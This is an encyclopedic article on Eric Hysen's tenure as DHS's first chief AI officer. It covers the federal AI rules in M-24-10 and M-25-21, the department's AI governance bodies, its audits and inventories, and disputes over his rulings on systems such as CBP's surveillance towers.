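# Eric Hysen as the first chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security

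## Hysen's appointment and the rules he had to apply

Eric Hysen is a software engineer and former US government official who served as chief information officer of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from February 2021 to January 2025. From September 2023 he was also the department's first chief AI officer, responsible for its use of artificial intelligence and for managing the risks. In 2024 the White House set government-wide rules for the post. Under them, Hysen decided which of the department's AI systems had to meet certain safeguards. His decisions covered systems that border and immigration officers used on the public.

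Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and moved many existing agencies into it. The department calls its agencies components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the ports of entry and patrols the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for asylum, residence and citizenship. Hysen said in *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), his testimony to a House subcommittee, that the department interacts with more people every day than any other federal agency.

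### Career and appointment

Hysen studied computer science at Harvard and worked at Google as a software engineer and program manager. He then became a founding member of the US Digital Service, a White House unit that brought technologists into government, and later ran its counterpart inside DHS, where his teams worked on immigration benefits, refugee admissions and international trade. The profile *Eric Hysen*, on the website of the federal Chief Information Officers Council, also lists work in California state government and in philanthropy, where he supported nonprofits working on immigration and criminal justice reform. He served on President Biden's transition team and became chief information officer of DHS on February 1, 2021.

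The January 2025 date of his departure comes from an online profile, me.sh's *Eric Hysen*, but it fits the change of administration that month. His next known post was at the business software company Salesforce, where he was in charge of bringing AI into the company's legal and corporate affairs, according to CDO Magazine's *Salesforce Names Eric Hysen Chief AI and Transformation Officer* (2025), dated August 29, 2025. He was still there in September 2026, when Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) profiled him.

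Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, named Hysen chief AI officer on September 14, 2023, according to *Eric Hysen*, the department's biography of him. Hysen testified to the House subcommittee the same day, and the cover of his written statement still gave only his older title. Biden signed his executive order on AI about six weeks later, on October 30, so the order did not create Hysen's job. The detailed rules followed on March 28, 2024.

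Mayorkas appointed Hysen chief AI officer in September 2023. DHS announced that Hysen would promote AI innovation and safety, advise the department's leaders, and stay on as chief information officer. He already co-chaired the AI task force that Mayorkas had set up that April. The task force had written the two policies, on AI and on face recognition, that DHS published the same day as the announcement. The announcement did not give Hysen the power to rule on a particular system or to excuse a component from a safeguard; he got those powers from the White House.

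### What Executive Order 14110 asked of agencies

Section 10 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, covered the government's own use of AI. Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, 150 days to write guidance, and he specified much of its content. Every agency would have to name a chief AI officer within 60 days of the guidance, and the large departments would also need an internal board of senior leaders, "or other appropriate mechanisms", to govern AI.

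OMB also had to write minimum risk practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to list the uses it would presume to have such effects. Biden suggested that the practices could include public consultation, data quality checks, tests for discrimination, public notice, continuous monitoring, and a chance for people to have a human consider AI-assisted decisions that went against them. But he also discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI.

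A separate part of the order gave the secretary of homeland security tasks related to AI in critical infrastructure, such as updating safety guidelines for infrastructure operators and setting up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board.

### M-24-10: offices and deadlines

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, better known by its memo number, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days she had been given. The memo gave agencies until May 27 to designate a chief AI officer. Agencies that already had one, as DHS did, had to consider whether that person needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else.

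Young allowed an agency to give the post to its chief information officer if that person had significant expertise in AI, but in large departments a primary role of the chief AI officer had to be AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general". That arrangement creates some tension, since a chief information officer is responsible for delivering technology. The job description adds to the tension by making the same official responsible for advocating the benefits of AI, removing barriers to its use, policing compliance with the safeguards, and granting exceptions to them.

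The department also had to set up its governance board by May 27. The deputy secretary had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and neither could delegate the role. The board had to include privacy, civil rights, legal, budget and procurement officials, among others, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. By September 24, 2024, 180 days after the memo, each agency had to publish a plan for complying with it. Agencies also had to publish an AI use case inventory every year, listing each specific use of AI. From 2024 on, they had to mark which uses affected rights or safety.

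### Which systems came under the safeguards

Young's memo defined AI broadly, as any system that learns from data, however simple and whether or not a human supervised it, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The memo did not cover AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies did not have to follow its safeguards.

Within that boundary, the safeguards applied to two kinds of AI:

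- **Rights-impacting AI** is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, their equal opportunities, or their access to critical government services.
- **Safety-impacting AI** covers systems whose output either triggers an action directly or is a principal basis for a decision, where the result could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information.

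Which tools the rules cover depends largely on the words "principal basis". Young defined more than two dozen terms in the memo, but not this one. Suppose software flags certain travelers for extra questioning, and an officer reads the flag alongside a passport and the traveler's answers. A reasonable person could argue that the flag is a principal basis for what the officer does next, or that it is one input among several. The phrase "specific individual or entity" is similarly open to argument when a tool watches a place rather than a named person.

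Young attached lists of uses presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting unless someone shows otherwise, to limit that kind of argument. Much of the rights list matches DHS's work, including risk assessments related to immigration, asylum or detention; the use of biometrics or social media monitoring to decide who may cross the border; tracking people's location for immigration purposes; and forecasting migration. For law enforcement, it also includes face and fingerprint matching, license plate readers and the identification of suspects. The safety list includes detecting dangerous weapons and moving vehicles autonomously.

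The presumption had a lower threshold than the definitions. It applied to AI that agencies used, or expected to use, "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. A system could therefore fall under the presumption because it significantly influenced a decision, even if it was not a principal basis for that decision. In such cases, the chief AI officer could make the final determination that the system did not meet the definition, and the safeguards then no longer applied to it.

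Young put conditions on this power. The chief AI officer had to base each determination on a documented risk assessment of the specific system and its context, and could not delegate the decision. He had to report it to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence, and the agency had to recertify it every year and publish a summary as far as the law allowed. OMB did not have to approve determinations beforehand, so the main check on a bad one was its later disclosure to OMB and, in most cases, the public.

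### The minimum practices

Nine practices applied to both kinds of AI. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. It then had to test the system under conditions close to real use. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system had to review the assessment and the test results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

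Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the real-world testing and human review at least once a year, and deal with new risks. It had to train operators, including on how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It also had to identify the decisions in which the AI could not act without additional human oversight, and describe the system in plain language in the public inventory.

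Agencies had six further duties for rights-impacting AI. They had to check whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups or used innocuous data as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and consult the communities it affected. They then had to keep monitoring for discrimination, notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, give them a way to have a human reconsider it, and let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human.

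The public would be most likely to notice these last duties, but Young qualified them heavily. Agencies could delay notice during an active investigation. They did not have to offer an opt-out from tools used solely for criminal investigations or for work against fraud and cyberattacks. Deportation proceedings are civil, so that exception did not automatically cover immigration enforcement. Even where no exception applied, agencies had to offer the opt-out and human reconsideration only "where practicable".

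### Waivers, extensions and the December deadline

Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to make their rights- or safety-impacting systems comply, and had to stop using any that did not until they did. The rule was unusually strict for a management memo, and Young provided two ways to soften it.

The chief AI officer could personally grant a waiver excusing a system from one or more of the practices. The others stayed in force, whereas a determination that a system was not rights- or safety-impacting removed them all. To grant a waiver, he had to find in writing that following the practice would, on balance, leave people less safe or their rights less secure, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The reporting rules were the same as for determinations.

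The other was an extension of up to one year, which only OMB could grant. An agency had to apply before October 15, 2024, explain why it could not comply in time, describe what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and set out a plan to comply. OMB would not renew an extension, so the latest possible deadline was December 1, 2025.

### What replaced these rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (presidential letter in White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, 2025). M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

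Brookings saw the new memo as reinforcing the Biden-era structure, and the trade publication MeriTalk found that it closely follows the earlier guidance. They are right about the offices and the paperwork. Vought kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards under the deputy secretaries, the public compliance plans and the yearly inventories. He merged the two kinds of AI into one category, high-impact AI, which still depends on whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their impact, have someone independent review the assessment, monitor the systems, train operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and take public feedback. They had until April 3, 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that falls short.

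The case for continuity is weaker for the protections given to people affected by AI. Vought dropped the duty to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions, the general right to opt out, and the explicit requirement to test whether performance differs between demographic groups. He also removed extensions and exempted small, short pilot programs certified by the chief AI officer. Young had already required public disclosure of waivers, though Brookings lists it as an addition.

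Vought also weakened the presumption that listed uses of AI are high-impact. He removed migration forecasting and the detection of emotion or deception from the list. A listed use is now presumed high-impact only if the AI already serves as a principal basis for a decision, whereas significant influence used to be enough.

M-25-21 also changed the chief AI officer's role. A White House fact sheet (2025) described the holders of the post as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a system in a presumed category was not rights- or safety-impacting. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can still reverse that decision and put the system back under the safeguards, and remains the only official who can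 grant a waiver.

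## The boards, the compliance plan and Hysen's account of the job

In his written testimony of September 14, 2023, Hysen described AI governance as "an extension" of the IT governance DHS already had, since more and more of the department's systems would use AI. As chief information officer, he already had legal authority over the department's technology, and he expected to use that authority over AI as well. He also promised to work "from day one" with the chief privacy officer and the officer for civil rights and civil liberties.

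He held the same view six months later. At a conference run by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike on March 19, 2024, he warned against creating "a head of AI in isolation", MeriTalk reported. He expected that nearly all software would come to involve AI, so agencies would also need good data management, good design and a strong IT office. Nine days later, M-24-10 required the chief AI officers of large departments to have AI specifically as a primary role.

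Hysen's argument is a reasonable defense of holding both posts. But IT governance is mostly about whether a system works, stays secure and is worth the money, and a system can meet all three standards and still treat a traveler unfairly. Hysen was relying on the privacy and civil rights offices to catch such unfairness, so they needed enough staff and the right procedures to do it.

### The promise and the risks he named

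Hysen made his case for AI to the House subcommittee mainly through examples. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day enter the country at the San Ysidro port of entry in San Diego, and officers have less than a minute to assess each one. In the case he described, a machine learning model took under 1.4 seconds to flag a suspicious pattern in a car's crossing history. An officer considered the alert and sent the car for a second inspection, where officers found over 75 kilograms of drugs. Hysen wrote that referrals from CBP's models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many referrals had turned up nothing, so it's hard to judge how accurate the models were or how many people they had delayed needlessly.

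He also cited an investigation of online child sexual abuse in which agents used machine learning to enhance old images and identified 311 previously unknown victims. Another example was an optional airport program that let travelers check a bag and board with just a photo. He expected AI to help USCIS officers process simpler immigration applications faster and to make it easier to apply for disaster grants.

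Hysen had also told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that he worried about adversaries using AI, and about bias or "unintended disparate impact" from the department's own use of it, according to the trade site HSToday. At the House hearing Clay Higgins, a Louisiana congressman with a background in law enforcement, asked whether AI could dull officers' instincts, much as GPS has left most people unable to read a map. Hysen acknowledged the risk but said DHS used AI as "decision support" and its officers remained responsible for law enforcement decisions. He added that paperwork also dulls officers' focus, and that AI could do some of it for them.

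Higgins said this was the answer he had hoped for, but the answer covered only part of his question. An officer can be fully responsible for a decision and still follow the software's suggestion nearly every time. M-24-10 later made the safeguards depend on how much an AI output contributed to a decision, so a system was not exempt just because an officer had the final say.

Hysen was franker at the CrowdStrike conference, where he said the steps needed to earn public trust in AI often "runs counter" to how police and security agencies usually work. FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS* quotes him on the need to build privacy, civil rights and transparency into every stage of the work rather than adding them at the end, as agencies had tended to do. He said DHS should use a new technology only if it was confident it was doing everything it could to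 use it responsibly, including going beyond what the law required.

Hysen also argued that as DHS got better at using AI within its own organization of 260,000 people, it could better support AI safety nationwide. With earlier technologies, such as the internet and the cloud, government had copied practices that industry had already worked out. With AI, both were learning at the same time, and he thought DHS could help establish practices for companies to follow.

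### The task force, the board and the AI Corps

Hysen co-chaired the AI Task Force with Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology. Mayorkas wanted the task force to advance the use of AI in the department's missions, and its members also wrote the 2023 policies that set limits on that use.

A second body, the AI Policy Working Group, included more of the officials whose job was to raise objections. HSToday lists its founders as Hysen, Kusnezov, the chief procurement officer, the head of policy, the chief privacy officer and the officer for civil rights and civil liberties. They were to recommend a lasting governance framework to Mayorkas and advise components on reducing risks. Components had to consult the group, but its role was only to advise them.

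The AI Governance Board ranked higher because M-24-10 made the deputy secretary its chair, with Hysen as vice-chair. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford study by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), found that all 24 large agencies required to have such a board, including DHS, referred to one in their compliance plans. The board's job was to govern the department's use of AI as a whole. The deputy secretary outranked Hysen, but the memo did not require Hysen to get the board's approval for a waiver or a ruling on a particular system.

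DHS also needed people who understood the technology, so in February 2024 it announced plans for an AI Corps of 50 specialists. Mayorkas and Hysen introduced the first 10 hires that June in a release (DHS, 2024), which said the recruits' work was to use AI responsibly in areas such as fentanyl trafficking, online child abuse and immigration services. FedScoop later reported that DHS had hired 31 people for the corps since February.

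Hysen planned to train more than 5,000 IT staff in AI and data skills. He also wanted a basic course for every DHS employee on how to use AI outputs and on the risks of bias and hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to make things up. Edwards (2024) reported these plans in *Eric Hysen on CIO Office’s Efforts to Advance AI Training*, but Hysen probably described them in late 2023, since he spoke of early 2024 as still to come.

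### The 2023 policies

In August 2023 Mayorkas signed Policy Statement 139-06, the department's first general policy on AI, which Congress had required in that year's defense authorization act. Components could acquire and use AI only in line with the Constitution and other law, and only where it made their work more effective. They could not use it to make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and similar traits, or for "improper" large-scale surveillance. The reach of these bans depends heavily on what counts as "inappropriate" or "improper". Nationality, for example, is a routine part of many immigration decisions, so officials still had to work out when considering it became inappropriate.

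Mayorkas also promised a risk management framework, for evaluating every use case early in its life, and a formal directive within 12 months. The directive arrived in January 2025, about five months late. The framework was still incomplete when the department's inspector general reported later that month.

Directive 026-11, on face recognition, was more specific. It required DHS to test the technology for unintended bias and review all existing uses. US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. In the airport program Hysen described to Congress, travelers who opted out had an officer check their identity in the usual way.

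Officers could not use a face recognition match as the sole basis for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action. The rule guards against the worst case, an arrest based only on a false match. It does much less when an officer adds one weak piece of evidence, because the match is then no longer the sole basis.

As chief information officer, Hysen was directly involved in enforcing this directive. HSToday reported that the chief information officer approved uses of face recognition together with the head of the relevant component. In urgent circumstances, he could provisionally approve a new use for 30 days, with notice to the policy, privacy and civil rights offices. The component then had 30 days to begin its compliance work, so officers could use a tool before anyone had started to review it.

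### The September 2024 compliance plan

Agencies explained in the compliance plans required by M-24-10 how they would update their internal policies, collect information for their inventories, remove barriers to responsible AI and decide which uses affected rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. They must update the plans every two years until 2036.

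Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*, the most detailed press account of the DHS plan, repeats M-24-10's long list of uses presumed to affect people's rights but attributes it to DHS. The list includes tenant screening, the detection of cheating in schools and the functions of medical devices, which have little to do with homeland security. A passage on buying biometric systems also comes from the memo, where it is addressed to "agencies" in general. Young only encouraged agencies to ask vendors for evidence that a system matches identities accurately, but the article says at one point that DHS components "must" do this. Neither passage is evidence that DHS set itself stricter rules than other agencies had.

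The rest is fairly modest. DHS said it would build on its AI roadmap to develop a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI. (The article calls this the White House's roadmap, but it probably means the one DHS had published that March.) DHS cited the task force and its policies on face recognition and commercial generative AI as evidence that it had already removed some barriers. The face recognition policy is an odd example because it mostly adds tests and restrictions, though citing it fits Hysen's view that agencies need public trust before they can use AI widely.

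Wang and colleagues found that the components pointed to the departmental plan instead of writing their own. The researchers saw consistency as an advantage of this approach, but warned that it can hide problems specific to one agency. That is a real drawback at DHS, where ICE's use of AI to decide whom to detain raises different questions from FEMA's use of it to draft disaster plans.

### The inspector general's audit

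When DHS (2024) published its new AI inventory on December 16, 2024, it said it was "exceeding government-wide standards" on transparency, accountability and responsible use. Its inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, published a much less favorable audit on January 30, 2025.

The auditors recognized DHS's AI-specific guidance, appointment of a chief AI officer, task force and working groups, and saw "notable progress" on policy, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). But DHS had never written a plan for carrying out the AI strategy it adopted in 2020, and it had not met some of the strategy's goals. The gap predated Hysen's tenure, but he had been chief information officer for almost four years by the time of the audit.

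The findings on the privacy and civil rights offices are more damaging to his approach, because he had presented those offices as partners in governing AI. Neither had the resources to monitor AI properly. The Privacy Office had no formal process for deciding which programs needed a privacy compliance review, or for following a review through to the end. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. The civil rights office had started but not finished a framework for assessing AI risks, and had no formal process for ongoing oversight. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* also quotes the auditors' finding that DHS had "limited evidence" to show why it considered its AI use consistent with federal requirements.

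Part of the reason was poor record-keeping. DHS and its components had no formal process for checking the information in their mandatory AI reports. They had documented 13 use cases at least a year after they should have reported them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Nancy Mace, who chaired the 2023 House hearing, had opened it with a similar complaint, citing Stanford researchers who had found an important face recognition program missing from the DHS inventory.

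The auditors' point was that DHS often could not show that its systems were compliant, which is a serious failing when the safeguards depend on the department's own assessments. None of this shows that a particular DHS system broke the law or harmed anyone. The auditors made 20 recommendations, and ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reported that DHS agreed with all of them. By then Trump was president and had revoked the order behind M-24-10, so officials with different priorities were responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

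### One official's power, and the waiver clause

By the end of 2024 Hysen ran the department's IT, approved its uses of face recognition, co-chaired the task force that wrote its AI policies, served as vice-chair of its AI board, and decided which systems could skip the federal safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named held another senior job, as Hysen did. Some of their interviewees said this was practical, given tight deadlines and budgets, and that insiders already knew their agency's systems. Chief AI officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time post, because the volume of AI work and the questions from Congress and the press could strain someone doing two jobs.

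DHS has a conflict of interest as well as a workload problem. A chief information officer who has backed a system has a reason to decide that it needs no safeguards, or that it can do without one of them. Privacy and civil rights officials could have pushed back if they had enough staff, but the inspector general found that they didn't. A good deal therefore depended on Hysen's judgment and restraint.

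To his credit, Hysen issued no waivers, but waivers were the narrower of his two powers. He could also find that a system did not affect rights or safety, which removed all the safeguards at once, and he made several such findings.

DHS replaced the 2023 policy statement with Directive 139-08 on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed it. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the uses the directive prohibited. DHS staff could no longer rely on AI alone to take enforcement action or deny someone government benefits, which extended the face recognition rule to all AI. They also could not use AI for unlawful or improper mass surveillance, or base decisions on improper consideration of a person's traits, emotional state or predicted behavior. According to *DHS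 Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025), the directive made the chief AI officer responsible for leading AI governance and oversight, and the chief information officer responsible for data standards and cybersecurity.

A revised version of the directive took effect in September 2026, long after Hysen had left. DHS kept most of the text, including the ban on improper mass surveillance, but added a clause that lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions. Hysen never had this power. Under M-24-10, he could waive only the minimum practices, and he would have had to report any waiver to OMB.

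Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that waivers never expire and require no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) also quotes Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. She acknowledged that waivers must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", but called the clause "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", because a competent chief AI officer could always write a justification.

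The condition prevents the chief AI officer from using the clause to authorize something illegal or to get around M-25-21, the current OMB memo, which has its own rules for waiving safeguards on high-impact AI. But it offers little protection where DHS has gone further than the law and OMB require. For example, DHS bans "improper" surveillance, and that ban may be the only rule against a program that is improper but legal. The chief AI officer can now waive the ban for such a program.

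The critics did not cite any waiver that DHS had granted, but they had a current case in mind. In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

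DHS also changed the chief privacy officer's duties in the revision. The officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it "complies" with the existing ones. An AI system can comply with every current privacy rule and still leave people with less privacy than before, and the new wording no longer requires the officer to prevent that.

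## The 2024 inventory and the systems Hysen ruled in or out

At the start of 2024, DHS did not have a reliable list of its AI systems, and Hysen could rule only on the ones he knew about. That February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the two cybersecurity entries in the department's AI inventory. One was not AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DHS reviewed new entries, but officials acknowledged that the review did not include confirming that a tool was AI.

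The mislabeled tool, Automated Scoring and Feedback, rated the reliability of shared reports about cyber threats. GAO said the mistake "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’*. The other tool looked for personal information in the same kind of report. GAO found that DHS fully followed four of 11 recommended practices for this tool and partly followed five. DHS had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable.

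DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. In October 2024 it made an inventory manager in each component responsible for the accuracy of that component's entries and had a department-level lead check them. In January 2025 it finished the last of the other fixes, which concerned the personal information tool.

DHS had also left real AI systems out of the inventory, and these omissions matter more for the safeguards. The inspector general's audit found that DHS had initially omitted 66 use cases, including ICE's face recognition system, from its mandatory reports, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

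### The December 2024 inventory

DHS published its new inventory on December 16, 2024, with 158 active use cases, up from 67 in 2023. The new spreadsheet had 54 data fields, up from 17. Most entries in the archived 2023 list, DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, had little more than a description, the AI techniques involved and the stage of development.

The inventory more than doubled in a year, to 158, but part of the increase came from fuller reporting rather than greater use of AI. In a post on the DHS website, Hysen explained that staff had searched for unlisted systems and reconsidered sensitive ones that the department had previously kept off the list. The AI Governance Board had told them to disclose as much as possible. Staff also merged near-duplicates and stopped counting ideas that had never been built.

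Hysen classed 39 use cases as rights- or safety-impacting. Ten were still in development and 29 were in use. He found that 24 of those 29 met the minimum practices, and OMB gave DHS more time for the other five. Fourteen of the 29 used face recognition or face capture. For these, Hysen's staff reviewed the approvals DHS had already given under its 2023 face recognition directive, which he considered largely stricter than M-24-10. Only the other ten compliant systems went through a new department-wide review.

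The 39 cases made up about 25% of the department's active total. In *AI in Action* (2025), federal chief information officer Clare Martorana put the share across government at about 13%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the government-wide total included retired systems. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) counts all 198 entries in the DHS inventory, active or not, and puts the department's share at 20%. Late submissions from other agencies had also raised the government-wide figure to about 16% by January 23, 2025, based on the totals in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). DHS was still above average, which is to be expected because it polices borders and decides who may stay in the country.

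DHS stood out more for needing few extensions. Across government, 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting cases reported by mid-December received one, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). DHS's record reflects well on Hysen, though the department judged its own compliance. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, criticized it for not using a third party, although M-24-10 did not require one.

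DHS could also comply with M-24-10 without offering appeals or opt-outs, because the memo required them only "where practicable". New America, a think tank, found no DHS use case that let people appeal or contest an AI-assisted decision, and few chances to opt out except at airports and checkpoints. By Martorana's count, nearly half of rights-impacting cases across government offered an appeal, an opt-out or both.

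New America also found that DHS had left questions about adverse impacts, differences between demographic groups, and appeals blank in 90% of cases. Many of the blanks are unsurprising, since only a fifth of the entries were subject to the safeguards. But even if every answer came from that fifth, about half of the systems subject to the safeguards had no answers.

DHS left its intelligence offices and national security systems out of the inventory because they came under a separate presidential memorandum. It promised to explain in April 2025 how it would meet the memorandum's rules. The inventory also excluded most research projects and ordinary commercial products such as spam filters. Shah found that DHS had marked some systems "retired" only because it had decided they were not AI, so they may still have been in use.

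### The surveillance towers

CBP's autonomous surveillance towers are the best-documented example of how Hysen ruled a system out. The towers stand along the border and use various sensors to detect people, animals and vehicles. AI then works out whether an object is a person or just has a similar shape. The decision had four steps:

1. M-24-10 presumed that the towers affected people's rights, because CBP used them to monitor physical locations for law enforcement.
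2. CBP's senior AI official reviewed the system with lawyers and subject experts and made an initial determination.
3. The department's chief information officer, chief privacy officer and civil rights officer had their offices review CBP's answer.
4. Hysen, as chief AI officer, made the final decision.

Hysen was also the chief information officer, so his office was one of the three at the third step. He did not publish what CBP or the other two offices had recommended.

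Hysen ruled that the towers were neither rights- nor safety-impacting. Agents reviewed every image alert before deciding whether to act, so in his view the AI was not a principal basis for a decision affecting anyone's rights. He said he would change his mind if the AI predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out without human review.

Hysen then ordered CBP to meet the minimum practices anyway, by February 1, 2025, because of the public interest in the towers. The order was a sensible way to limit the harm if his ruling was wrong, but because he had ruled the towers out, it depended on his authority alone. The deadline fell 12 days after Trump took office, and Hysen had already left. DHS does not appear to have announced whether CBP met it.

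Hysen's condition about human review may not hold for long. The Markup (2024) reported that in March 2024 only one of 12 components at the engineering center behind CBP's border technology was autonomous, and that CBP planned to automate nine. It described the main goal as handing surveillance decisions to AI, with almost no human involvement between a person's crossing and their interception. The yearly recertification under M-24-10 would have been a natural time to check whether agents still reviewed every alert, but OMB replaced the memo before the first recertification was due.

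CBP's plans for where to use the technology have also grown. The Intercept (2025) reported, citing a presentation to vendors, that CBP was looking for "advanced AI" to watch urban residential areas. In April 2026, news emerged that CBP had asked to put an autonomous tower on a ridge overlooking most of San Clemente, California, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). CBP said the tower was for watching activity at sea.

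Hysen's ruling covered the AI but not the cameras, which intrude on privacy whether or not software sorts the images. DHS had warned in 2014 that border cameras could film people entering a doctor's office or attending a rally. *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*, an Intercept article reposted by Reader Supported News, reports that GAO found in 2024 that the tower program failed all six of the privacy policies GAO checked. But the AI lets a few agents watch many places, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the cameras.

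### The photo check, an easier case

Hysen wrote that he had ruled out 27 use cases in presumed categories, including the towers. The FAQ in DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024), published the same day, gives the number as 24, with no explanation for the difference.

One of the others was a USCIS tool that checks whether a photo submitted with an online work permit application is good enough to print on the card, and warns the applicant if it isn't. Under M-24-10, the tool was presumed to affect rights because it used biometrics in connection with access to an immigration service. Hysen ruled that it did not, because the applicant could ignore the warning and USCIS did not consider it when deciding the application.

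This ruling is easy to accept because the applicant sees the output and can do something about it, and the decision would be the same without the tool. With the towers, a person crossing the desert doesn't see the alert and can't correct it, and without the alert an agent might never have looked at that image.

### The five extensions

| Tool | Agency | Use |
|---|---|---|
| CBP Translate | CBP | Informal conversations across a language barrier, but not formal interviews |
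| Babel | CBP | Automated searches of social media and other public sources |
| Fivecast ONYX | CBP | Similar searches; CBP planned to drop it in 2025 to save money |
| Passive Body Scanner | CBP | Finding hidden objects on pedestrians, which can lead to a pat-down |
| Video Analysis Tool | ICE's investigations arm | Cropping faces from video evidence to compare with government databases |

OMB extended the deadline for all five to December 1, 2025, though Hysen expected to need much less time. He explained all five extensions by saying that DHS needed more information from vendors about where the data came from, how the models were trained, how accurate they were, and how to monitor their performance. So officers were already using these tools on the public before the department knew enough about how they worked.

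Hysen wrote that CBP used Babel and Fivecast ONYX to research people whom officers had already identified by other means. The inventory suggests broader uses. According to Just Security's January 2025 critique, *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, Babel also helped pick out travelers for additional screening, and Fivecast produced risk assessments. Choosing whom to screen is more consequential than researching someone already under suspicion.

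DHS does not appear to have reported whether it brought any of the five into compliance, or whether CBP dropped Fivecast as planned. The December 2025 deadline probably stopped applying when OMB replaced M-24-10. Shah believed in April 2025 that many of the department's social media monitoring programs, including Babel, were still in use.

### The dispute over "a principal basis"

Just Security, a law and policy site, praised DHS for leading its peers in transparency but thought it had applied M-24-10 too narrowly. Just Security read "a principal basis" to mean that an AI output has to be an important factor in a decision, but not necessarily the main one. DHS seemed to use a stricter test, under which a tool did not affect rights if a human reviewed its output.

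Just Security gave the towers as its first example. It argued that the alert's whole purpose is to start a chain of events in which agents find, stop and detain people. It also cited automation bias as a reason not to rely on human review.

In his published reasoning, Hysen did not always treat human review as enough to keep a system out of the rights-impacting category. He classed ICE's Hurricane Score, which predicts whether a person will stop complying with immigration monitoring, as rights-impacting even though officers reviewed it and it was only one of many factors in their decisions. He therefore accepted that "a principal basis" for a decision need not be the main one. He seems to have distinguished a score that judges a particular person from an alert that a person is present.

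That difference is real, but knowing that someone is present can matter a great deal when agents are deciding whom to intercept. Hysen's ruling on the towers is sound only if agents actually make their own judgment after each alert. He could have supported it by publishing how often agents dismissed alerts, or how many interceptions began with one. Without such figures, Just Security has the stronger argument on the towers.

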